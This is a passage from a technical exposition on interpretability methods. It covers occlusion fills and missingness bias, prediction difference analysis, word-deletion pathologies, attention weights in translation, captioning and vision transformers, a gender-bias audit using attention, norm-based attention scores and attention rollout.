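The same thing happened across the whole set. On the intact photographs, ResNet-50 spread its predictions about evenly over the 1,000 classes. After Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each photograph, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, a changed prediction usually had little to do with the original one, as measured by how closely the two class names are related in WordNet, a hierarchical database of words. The transformer's predictions stayed evenly spread, and when they changed, they tended to move to a related class.

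Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias. The label "crossword puzzle" makes some sense, since it describes the black squares covering the picture rather than the original image. Lost evidence alone cannot explain the result, because ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. They judged relevance from a gradient map, which they describe as a rough guide.

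The bias also affected attribution maps. LIME, a widely used method, hides random sets of regions and fits a linear equation to the outputs, much as ContextCite does with sentences. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight fill colours: black, white and six saturated colours. The top-ranked regions for two different colours overlapped little more than random selections would. Blacking out the top-ranked regions changed ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as blacking out random ones. The top regions of the transformer's own LIME map had a clearly larger effect than random ones. Its maps also agreed perfectly across colours, but this is not evidence of their quality, because deleting tokens involves no colour.

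For ResNet-50, filling with the mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. A blurred fill reduced the bias without eliminating it. But Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise photographs they had blurred completely, so the blur had left some evidence in place. A small change in the output after blurring could mean that the fill barely disturbs the network, or that the network can still use what the fill was supposed to hide.

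Token deletion accounts for only part of the transformer's advantage. When Jain and colleagues painted squares black for the transformer as well, it showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and deleting tokens reduced the bias further. Unlike ordinary occlusion, deletion requires access to the inside of the model, and the hidden region has to follow the token grid. An incomplete set of tokens is also off-distribution for a transformer trained only on complete images. To test whether this mattered, Jain and colleagues trained another copy with half of the tokens missing, and it behaved much like the original.

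Most of these experiments removed many squares at once, so they apply more directly to LIME and RISE, which hide large parts of an image in every run, than to a single occluder moving across a photograph. The bias was also smaller for very large squares. A single square can still distort a map, but these figures don't measure how much.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about microscope images of tissue. They warn that filling part of a slide with zeros or a solid colour creates something that is not tissue and distorts the resulting attribution. They base this warning on a review of the field and give no measurement of the effect. Jain and colleagues measured the same mechanism in photographs, but the size of the effect could be quite different on tissue slides.

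### Averaging over likely contents

Instead of choosing one fill, a researcher can ask what the hidden region might have contained and average the model's output over the possibilities. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, developed this idea for images under the name prediction difference analysis. Let $x_{\setminus r}$ be the image without region $r$, and let $z$ stand for possible contents of that region. The probability of class $c$ with the region unknown is

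$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \sum_z p(z \mid x_{\setminus r})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, z).$$

The second factor is the classifier's output with $z$ pasted into the gap. The first is the probability that the gap contained $z$, given the rest of the image. The region's score, called the weight of evidence, is

$$\text{WE}_r = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus r})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{\setminus r})}.$$

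The logarithm helps with very confident classifiers. In the earlier example, hiding a dog's face halved a lead of 10 but barely changed the probability. The weight of evidence there is 7.2, which would stand out on a map.

Nobody can sum over every possible content of even a small square, so the method needs approximations. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's earlier version, from 2008, ignores the surroundings. For images, this means filling the square with pixels from the same position in other photographs, so a patch of sky may cover the middle of a dog. Zintgraf and colleagues assume that a region's contents depend mainly on the pixels immediately around it. They hide a square 10 pixels wide and use the two-pixel border around it to draw 10 possible fills from a multivariate normal distribution, which captures how neighbouring pixel values vary together.

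The method is slow because the square moves one pixel at a time. A 224-pixel image has 215 positions in each direction, or 46,225 in total. With 10 fills at each position, the model must run 462,250 times. Zintgraf and colleagues report that each image took 20 minutes for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG, three CNNs of the time, on a graphics processor.

In the ostrich and saxophone examples, fills based on surrounding pixels gave maps more concentrated on the object than pasted material did. This comparison is visual, and a map concentrated on the object is plausible but not necessarily faithful. A photograph whose three most probable classes were all kinds of elephant better shows what the method can add. Maps of the raw scores for these classes looked alike, while maps of the final probabilities highlighted the ears as the feature that separated one kind from the others.

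A normal distribution fitted to small squares can continue a colour or an edge but can't produce a convincing eye, so the fills still fall short of real photographic content. Zintgraf and colleagues expected more sophisticated generative models to improve the results but require considerably more computation.

### When infilling restores the evidence

An image generator can fill the gap with something that looks real, which removes the flat square and its edges, but it can also put back what the researcher meant to hide. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 with the face visible and 0.30 with the face replaced by something else. Given the dog's body, a good generator paints a dog's face in 95 of 100 attempts. The average output is then 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.87. The face therefore gets a score of 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03, although the probability falls by 0.60 when something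 else replaces the face.

The low score on the face follows from the formula, and a better generator lowers it further. Zintgraf and colleagues explain that a region scores highly only if it matters to the prediction and is hard to predict from its surroundings. They regard the second condition as an advantage, because a predictable region is redundant. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a region adds to the rest of the picture, but the low score is misleading for someone who wants to know which pixels the classifier responds to.

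The difference could do most harm when a classifier relies on a shortcut. A generator trained on the images that Dembinsky and colleagues used could learn which coloured square goes with which garment and, given the garment, paint the matching square back into the corner. The map would then be almost blank at the square, even if the classifier relied on it. With infilling, the map depends on both the classifier and the generator.

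### Deleted and masked words

A sentence with a word deleted can be as unlike the training data as a photograph with a grey square over part of it. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed words one at a time, choosing each from among the least important, until they could remove no more without changing the model's answer.

They used three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the two question tasks they shortened only the question, and in the third only the second sentence. The remaining text averaged 2.3 words in each question task and 1.5 words in the third. One question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence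 rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

People given the shortened inputs did much worse. They were tested on 200 examples per task, all of which the models had answered correctly. Human accuracy fell from 76% to 41% on questions about pictures, and accuracy measured by word overlap fell from 81 to 32 on questions about paragraphs. But for sentence pairs where neither relation held, people scored about the same, 55% with the full sentence and 53% with the shortened one.

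Feng and colleagues attribute the models' behaviour to overconfidence on inputs unlike those in training. Part of it may have a simpler explanation, because the models still had the paragraph or picture, and "yellow" is a sensible answer to "flower?" when the picture shows a yellow flower. The models also date from before pretrained transformers became standard, so the numbers may not apply to current systems. Even so, the experiment shows that a confident prediction after deletion is poor evidence that the remaining words would justify the answer to a human reader.

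Leave-one-out scores can still be accurate in such cases. One example used a paragraph about where the Panthers and the Broncos had practised before the Super Bowl. In a question about the Broncos, "Broncos" was the least important word to the model, and deleting it barely changed the model's confidence. A map that left the word blank would look wrong to a reader but would correctly show that the model wasn't using it. Feng and colleagues attribute the fault to the model. They also found that the scores could be unstable. In another question, deleting one other word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important.

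Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to off-distribution inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. On inputs unlike any in the data, the output depends partly on the random starting weights and on design choices, and so does the explanation. The more common objection is that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was lost or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues reply that, for a particular trained model, replacing the features is clearly what caused the output to change.

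One example is a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for missing text. Every score then compares the classifier's output for the word with its output for the mask token. But the token never appeared in the training data, so the classifier was never taught what to output for it.

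Hase and colleagues compared ways of replacing tokens by removing 20%, 50% or 80% of them at random and measuring how much accuracy fell. They tested two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, on sentence pairs and film reviews, training each model ten times with different random seeds. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked other tokens from attending to the hidden ones. Replacing a token's vector with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token, and deleting tokens was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention.

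Infilling, in which a language model proposed likely replacements and the researchers averaged over them, did worst, with accuracy regularly more than 10 points below the best method. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a stand-in for how far an input is off-distribution, but it seems least reliable for infilling. A language model that replaces "dreadful" with "delightful" produces a normal review with the opposite meaning, so accuracy falls even though the input isn't strange. The result is still a reason not to assume that realistic fills are neutral.

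Their remedy was to include masked inputs in training. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This improved accuracy on inputs with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

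Training on masked inputs also changed how important words appeared to be. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues used random search to look for the tokens whose removal most reduced a model's confidence. Removing these tokens lowered confidence by an average of 56 percentage points in ordinary models and 32 in models trained on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that off-distribution inputs distort the measurement. But models trained on masked inputs may also depend less on any small set of tokens, so part of the gap may be a real difference in behaviour.

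Feng and colleagues instead fine-tuned their models to be uncertain about the shortened inputs, which raised the average length of a reduced question about a paragraph from 2.3 to 5.0 words with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary examples. Both remedies work best for a model that is not yet deployed. Hase and colleagues point out that if a second model is trained only to explain the first, the resulting maps explain the second model. The same applies to ResNet-50, whose missingness bias Jain and colleagues greatly reduced by blacking out half of each image during training.

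### What to report and vary

Anyone publishing an occlusion map should state the fill value, the size of the occluder, the stride, and whether the map shows scores or probabilities. Without these details, readers can't reproduce the map or tell what is being compared. Anyone publishing a map for a transformer should also state whether the hidden tokens were blacked out, masked or deleted.

The fill is worth varying first, because testing a second one takes only another set of runs. The two fills should be prone to different errors. Black and white work well together for photographs because no region matches both, and a blurred fill adds a comparison without hard edges. For a voltage signal, a researcher could replace the hidden cycle with a normal one, which would remove an interruption instead of leaving it unchanged. A region that ranks highly under every fill is a safer finding than one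 that ranks highly under a single fill, although Jain and colleagues' results show that several solid colours can share the same bias.

It also helps to record which class's score rises when the target class's score falls. If "tennis ball" replaces "dog" once the dog's face is hidden, the model is probably using what remains of the photograph. If "crossword puzzle" replaces it wherever the occluder is placed, the model is probably responding to the occluder.

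Occluder size can affect one measure more than another. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of window lengths, short windows clearly reduced the overlap with the true disturbance, but the share of the map's total that fell on the disturbance stayed between 0.68 and 0.69 in the maps they used for that measure. Reporting only the share would make the choice of window look almost irrelevant. The stride was 8 samples throughout, so the results don't show how much stride matters. A user can test this for a particular model by repeating a few maps at half the stride and checking whether the same regions still rank highest.

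## How attention weights are computed, displayed and read

Attention maps don't require an occluder or a fill value, but saving the attention weights requires access to the model's internals. The two common formulas for computing these weights are additive attention and dot-product attention.

### Additive attention

In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) designed additive attention for a network that translates English into French. Earlier networks of this kind compressed the whole English sentence into one fixed-length vector, from which a second network, the decoder, generated the translation. Translation quality fell sharply on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues kept one vector for each English word, so the decoder could use a different mixture of them for each French word.

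Let $h_j$ be the vector for the English word at position $j$, and let $s_{i-1}$ be the decoder's hidden state just before it writes French word $i$. The decoder computes

$$e_{ij} = v_a^\top \tanh(W_a s_{i-1} + U_a h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j .$$

The score $e_{ij}$ measures how well position $j$ fits the decoder's current state. The matrices $W_a$ and $U_a$ transform the two vectors so that they can be added, which gives the method its name. The tanh function squeezes each component of the sum between –1 and 1, and the vector $v_a$ turns the result into a single number. The network learns $W_a$, $U_a$ and $v_a$ during training, without labels showing which English word corresponds to which French one. The second formula is the softmax function, applied to positions instead of classes, and its result $\alpha_{ij}$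 is the attention weight. The third formula is the weighted sum, which the decoder uses along with its hidden state and the previous French word to choose the next word.

Suppose an English sentence has three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, as in the dog, cat and horse example. The weights are again about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the words' vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weighted sum is (0.755, 0.335).

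Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, because only the differences between scores matter. A weight of 0.665 therefore means that a position fits better than the others, but it may still fit badly. The weight also depends on the other words' scores. If the sentence had a fourth word with a score of 2, the first word's weight would drop from 0.665 to 0.40, although its own score and vector hadn't changed. This makes it hard to compare weights between sentences, especially sentences of different lengths.

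### Queries, keys and values

The transformer uses scaled dot-product attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, describe in terms of queries, keys and values. In self-attention, the network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens to get the weights, and then averages the values:

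$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

Here $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, $o_i$ is the output for token $i$, and $d_k$ is the number of components in a query or key. The network computes the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ by multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding the results. When all the queries, keys and values are stacked in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the same calculation is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. In Bahdanau and colleagues' translator, the decoder state serves as the query, and $h_j$ serves as both key and value.

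The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the number of components in the vectors. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product of 64 of them has a standard deviation of 8. Without the division, the three scores in the example would be 16, 8 and 0, and the first token would receive more than 99.9% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such extreme weights leave gradients too small for training to work well. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), the formula is still widely used, and the network can compute the weights without processing the tokens in sequence.

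A display has to show which token supplied the query, because "film" may give "good" a weight of 0.6 while "good" gives "film" 0.05. The weights a token gives add up to 1, but the weights it receives can add up to much more or less. In a decoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In "The film was not good", a language model built this way cannot give "not" any weight when it processes "film".

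### Heads, layers and the weights a picture leaves out

Each transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices, because a single weighted average per token would blur different kinds of information together. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another matrix. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads. On English–German translation, their model scored 25.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 24.9 for a version with one head and 25.4 for one with 32.

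A model with 12 layers and 12 heads in each layer produces 144 attention matrices for every input. For a text of 128 tokens, each matrix contains 128 × 128 weights, or about 2.4 million across all the matrices. A vision transformer with the same number of layers and heads that cuts a 224-pixel image into 16-pixel squares has 196 image tokens and a classification token, so it produces about 5.6 million weights. An attention map of how the classification token weights the image tokens in one head of the last layer shows 196 of these weights, fewer than one in 28,000.

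Averaging over heads uses more of the weights, but it can create a pattern that no head has. If one head puts all its weight on "not" and another puts all its weight on "good", their average is 0.5 on each. Showing only the head with the clearest picture hides the heads whose pictures made less sense. Bahdanau and colleagues' translator doesn't require this choice, since it has only one attention matrix for each pair of sentences.

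An attention map is the same for every possible answer, whichever head it comes from. The translator computes its weights before it chooses the next French word, so they would be the same whichever word it chose. Likewise, a vision transformer that classifies from its classification token computes the scores for all classes from the same vector. Its attention maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" would therefore be identical, whereas Rudin's two heat maps were only similar. Explaining why the model scored one class higher than another requires additional information, such as a gradient for each class.

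### Alignment grids in translation

Bahdanau and colleagues displayed their weights as a grid with the English words along one side, the French words along the other, and brighter squares for larger weights. The grid was mostly bright along the diagonal, because the two languages usually put words in a similar order. The order is reversed when "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne". There, the network gave "Area" the largest weight for "zone", and the largest weight then moved back one English word for each French word that followed. For the "l'" in "l'homme", the network put weight on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

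"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" concludes that the grid of attention weights shows which English words were "considered more important" for each French word. This reading assumes that $h_j$, the vector for English word $j$, represents only that word. But according to the paper, each $h_j$ contains information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words around position $j$. It joins the hidden states of two RNNs, one that reads the sentence forwards and one that reads it backwards. The vector for "the" may therefore already contain enough information about "man" to produce "l'", and the vector for "Area" may contain much of the information about "European Economic".

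This reading also assumes that the English words act mainly through the current weighted sum. But the decoder also uses its hidden state and the previous French word. "Européenne" is a natural next word after "zone économique", and the decoder may have learned that pattern. When Bahdanau and colleagues trained their translator on sentences of up to 50 words, adding attention raised its BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. This is good evidence that the mechanism as a whole matters, but it doesn't test any single weight. The grids cover four sentences, three of which the researchers chose at random from sentences of moderate length with no unknown words.

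### Heat maps for image captions

In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied the same idea to photographs. Their captioning model represents the image as a 14-by-14 grid of vectors, so it computes 196 new weights before each word. To make a heat map, they enlarged the grid 16 times and blurred it, so the map looks smooth even though it is made from only 196 numbers. Each vector also responds to an area much larger than its own grid square, and Xu and colleagues note that these areas overlap heavily, so the bright part of a map shows only roughly where the information came from.

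"Show, Attend and Tell" describes a weight as the relative importance given to a location when the network blends the vectors, which is true by definition. The paper also takes the maps to show "what the model saw", including when it made a mistake, as in the caption "A woman holding a clock in her hand". This stronger reading assumes that the image affects each word only through the weighted vectors for that word. But in this model, the average of all 196 vectors sets the decoder's initial state. The whole photograph therefore influences the decoder before it computes any weights, and a region with almost no weight throughout the caption may still contribute to it.

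Two details of the main version also make the maps harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that encourages each location's weights to add up to about 1 over the caption, so some of the movement from region to region may come from this term rather than the content of the words. The network also multiplies the weighted sum by a number between 0 and 1 that it computes for each word. If that number is 0.05 for the word "of", the image contributes very little at that step, but the heat map looks as vivid as any other because its weights still add up to 1 across the image.

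"Show, Attend and Tell" also tests "hard" attention, which treats the weights as probabilities, uses them to draw one image location at random for each caption word, and passes on only that location's vector. The drawn location supplies the only new image information for that word, so it supports a stronger claim about what the model used than a weight in an average does. But the decoder's initial state still contains information from the rest of the image.

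Xu and colleagues report that the maps "correspond very strongly with human intuition", which is evidence that the maps are plausible. They didn't test whether hiding the bright regions changed the words the model produced.

### Heads that track syntax

Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention might make models more interpretable, and illustrated this with drawings of individual heads. In one drawing, several heads linked the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult". *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured how consistently heads link words in such relations. It studied a version of BERT with 144 heads, trained on English text to predict hidden words and whether one passage follows another.

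They used newspaper sentences in which linguists had marked the grammatical relations. For each word, they took the other word that received the most weight from a head as that head's prediction. For "apple" in "ate the apple", the correct prediction was "ate". They compared the best head for each relation with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
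|---|---|---|---|
| Article and noun | *the* cat | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | ate the *apple* | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | *was* eaten | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive and noun | *her* book | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition and its object | on the *table* | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying a noun | *oil* price | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb | *dogs* bark | 58.5% | 45.5% |
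| All relations, one head | | 34.5% | 26.3% |

For some relations between words, a single head is far more accurate than a rule based on word order. For others, such as one noun modifying another, the best of the 144 heads is barely more accurate than the rule. Clark and colleagues also found a head that linked a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of it 65% of the time. Picking the nearest earlier mention with the same main word was right 52% of the time, and a rule-based system was right 69% of the time.

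No single head covers all of grammar, but the heads contain more information together. A simple classifier that combined the weights of all 144 heads identified the word that governs each word 61% of the time. Adding information about the words themselves raised this to 77%, while a network given only the words and the distances between them reached 58%. When Clark and colleagues replaced BERT's trained layers with random ones, accuracy fell from 77% to 30%, so the information comes from training and not just from the network's design.

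These results support the claim that the weights contain information about syntax, since the researchers checked the weights against independent annotations. Claiming that BERT relied on a direct-object head for a particular answer would also require assuming that later layers used that head's output. Clark and colleagues don't claim this. They say they want to know what the model has learned, and that a head that tracks a relation is an important finding even if the model makes little use of it on some tasks.

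The percentages also don't reflect the size of the weights. A head is counted as correct whether its weight on the right word is 0.9 or 0.1, provided that no other word receives more. Clark and colleagues exclude the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, which often receive more than half of a head's attention, so the weight on the right word may be small even when the head is counted as correct.

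### Object outlines in vision transformers

The usual display for a vision transformer arranges the classification token's last-layer attention weights on the image tokens as a grid over the photograph. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, found that these maps can trace the outlines of objects even when the model was trained without labels. Their training method, DINO, uses two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's output on different crops of the same photograph, and the teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes the default setup, in which the student processes two large crops and eight small ones, while the teacher processes only the large ones.

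To measure the outlines, Caron and colleagues kept the most heavily weighted image tokens until they had 60% of the total weight, then compared this mask with the object's true outline. They divided the area shared by the mask and the object by the total area the two covered. With 16-pixel squares, DINO scored 45.9%, a transformer trained on labels 27.3%, and a random comparison 22.0%. If the mask and the object were the same size, 45.9% would mean that about 63% of the mask lay on the object, and 27.3% would mean about 43%. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) still cites these figures to measure the difference between the two kinds of training.

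The masks in Caron and colleagues' illustrations come from the best head of each model. Different heads in the last layer highlight different objects or parts, so someone with a new photograph and no reference outline would have to guess which head to show. The masks also leave out 40% of the attention weight, which makes them look tidier than a map of all the weights would.

The comparison with true outlines shows that the weights contain information about where objects are. To conclude that the model recognises an object by the highlighted pixels, one must also assume that each image token in the last layer still represents mainly its own square, and that the output depends mostly on the heavily weighted tokens. The first assumption is doubtful because eleven earlier layers have mixed information between squares.

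Caron and colleagues report that the small transformer trained on labels classified 79.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 77.0% for a simple classifier using DINO's features. The transformer trained on labels was more accurate even though its attention maps outlined objects less cleanly. Since a model can classify accurately without producing clean outlines, a messy outline is weak evidence that it has learned the wrong thing.

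### Attention as evidence in a bias audit

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (*Bias in Bios*, 2019) used attention weights to study gender bias in classifiers that predict a person's occupation from an online biography. They collected 397,340 biographies covering 28 occupations and removed the first sentence of each, which states the occupation. They trained each type of classifier twice, once on the remaining text and once after deleting first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mr".

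One of the classifiers De-Arteaga and colleagues used to predict occupations from biographies was an RNN with additive attention, in which a learned constant replaces the decoder state. The model gives each word one weight and classifies the biography directly from the weighted sum, so there are no attention heads or layers to choose from. De-Arteaga and colleagues say they wanted a simple model that would be easy to interpret, and they write that the weights "indicate which tokens are most predictive". In a biography of Bill Gates, for example, the model gave "software" and "architect" very large weights and predicted "software engineer".

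They wanted to know which words could stand in for gender once the explicit ones were gone. They trained a similar network to predict gender from the shortened biographies, and it was right 68.2% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of men and women. When they added up the attention weights each word received, "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently had the highest totals. They then compared how much weight the two occupation classifiers gave these words. The one trained without explicit gender words gave "women" more weight in every occupation, which they took as a sign that it was using the word as a proxy for gender.

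This inference assumes that a larger weight means a larger influence on the prediction, and that the weight on "women" concerns gender. Both assumptions could be wrong. Weights have to add up to 1, so deleting words raises the weights of those that remain. If "she" had a weight of 0.2 and "women" 0.1, deleting "she" would raise "women" to 0.125 even if no other score changed. "Women" may also affect the prediction because it describes the work, as in "women's health", and the RNN's vector for it includes information from surrounding words. The weight also doesn't show whether the word made "nurse" more likely or "surgeon" less likely.

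De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared the two classifiers on the same biographies with "she" left in, which avoids the problem of deleted words. The classifier trained without "she" gave the word much more weight than the other did. They attribute this to its word vectors, which came from a larger collection of text and so already contained information about "she". But biographies containing "she" were unlike that classifier's training data, so its response to them may not match its behaviour on the shortened biographies.

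The study's main finding of bias doesn't depend on attention. A classifier without any attention mechanism, trained on text that included gender words, recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those the classifier recognised. Deleting the gender words narrowed the gaps between men and women, but the classifier still tended to recognise a higher share of whichever gender was more common in an occupation.

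De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested the effect of gender words directly by removing first names and swapping words such as "he" and "she". This changed 4.6% of the attention model's predictions. The swap covered only explicit gender words, so the evidence that "women" and "husband" acted as proxies still comes from the attention weights. Replacing "husband" with "wife" in the shortened biographies would have tested one of those proxies the same way and kept the sentence ordinary.

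## From attention weights to the contribution of each input

In their bias audit, De-Arteaga and colleagues interpreted a larger attention weight as a larger influence on the prediction. In a transformer, a token's attention weight can differ from its influence for three reasons. First, the weight multiplies a value vector, whose length varies. Second, in later layers, the vector at each position already holds information from many tokens. Third, each layer also carries every token's old vector forward along a path that bypasses attention.

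### The length of the weighted vector

The weights in the earlier example were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the three value vectors have lengths of 0.1, 2.0 and 1.0, the weighted vectors have lengths of 0.067, 0.49 and 0.09. The first token receives two-thirds of the attention but adds the least to the sum.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this observation into a measure. An attention head averages its value vectors and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W^O$. Because that step is linear, one can apply the matrix to each value vector first and write the head's output as

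$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O .$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $j$, and $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector. The norm-based score of position $j$ is the length $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. To score a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues add the heads' weighted vectors for position $j$ and take the length of the sum, so opposite vectors from two heads cancel out.

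They applied the measure to the 144 heads of BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around its average. This spread is modest, but for some tokens larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was –0.69 for the marker that separates the paragraphs, –0.25 for commas and full stops, and –0.06 for ordinary tokens. Correcting for length therefore matters most for markers and punctuation. Very common words also had short vectors, but their weights were about as large as those of rare words, so a map of the weights alone would tend to overstate the contribution of words like "the".

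Kobayashi and colleagues also compared the two measures on a German–English translation model, using sentences in which people had marked which German and English words correspond. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest norm. In the best layer, the alignment error was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. Two dedicated alignment programs had errors of 28.4% and 21.0%.

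These figures depend on which English word the researcher assigns to each row of weights. When the decoder has just read in "a" and is about to produce "student", its early layers attend to "ein" and its later layers to "Schüler". The errors of 29.8% and 25.0% come from pairing each row with the word just read in. Pairing each row with the word about to be produced, as in the previous section's alignment grids, gave errors of 47.7% and 41.4% in the best layer. Norms gave the lower error with both pairings, but the choice of word affected the error more than the choice of measure.

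Agreement with human alignments doesn't prove that the highlighted words determined the translation. Scoring a position by the length of its vector also ignores the vector's direction. If two positions contribute vectors of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions, each scores 0.5, although the vectors cancel. A long vector may also have no effect on the output if later layers never use its direction.

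### Information that has already moved

A norm-based score still belongs to a position in one layer, not to an input token. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, show why this matters with a small six-layer transformer that reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the right answer depends on "key". The model was correct 96% of the time, but in the examples they examined, its classification token spread its attention weights almost evenly over the sentence in the layers above the third. If earlier layers have already copied the information about "key" to every position, the classification token can get it from any of them, so its weights in a late layer can be even although the prediction depends on one word.

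In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) found the opposite trend in a vision transformer's attention weights. The classification token attended almost evenly in early layers and more selectively in later ones. They also measured, at each image token, how sensitive the class score was to a concept such as "striped". This sensitivity, by contrast, varied greatly between tokens in early layers and became more even with depth. They suggest that self-attention had spread the concept across the image. If so, a sharp attention map from a late layer highlights a few positions whose content is no longer local.

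The path that bypasses attention is called a residual connection. A layer adds the output of attention to each token's existing vector, so the token keeps its old content even if it attends only to other positions. The small network that follows attention in each layer also has a residual connection.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input tokens. Both begin by averaging each layer's heads into one matrix $A_\ell$ and adding the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection:

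$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I .$$

Attention rollout treats each entry of $\hat{A}_\ell$ as the proportion of information that passes between two positions. A route through the network carries the product of its entries, and an input token's share is the sum over all routes. Matrix multiplication does this calculation:

$$R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1 .$$

Suppose that a model has two tokens and two layers, with attention matrices

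$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the last layer, token 1 gives position 2 a weight of only 0.1. Averaging each matrix with the identity gives

$$\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_2\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.585 & 0.415 \\ 0.375 & 0.625 \end{pmatrix}.$$

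Input token 2 therefore has a share of 0.415 in the final vector of token 1. Most of this, 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, arrives through position 1, which took in information from token 2 in the first layer. The remaining 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 arrives through position 2, the route that looks direct.

The figure of 0.415 depends heavily on the assumption that half of every vector comes through the residual connection. Token 2's share would be 0.76 without the identity matrix, and 0.089 if the residual connection supplied 90% of each vector. Rollout uses one half for every layer, token and input without measuring the vectors.

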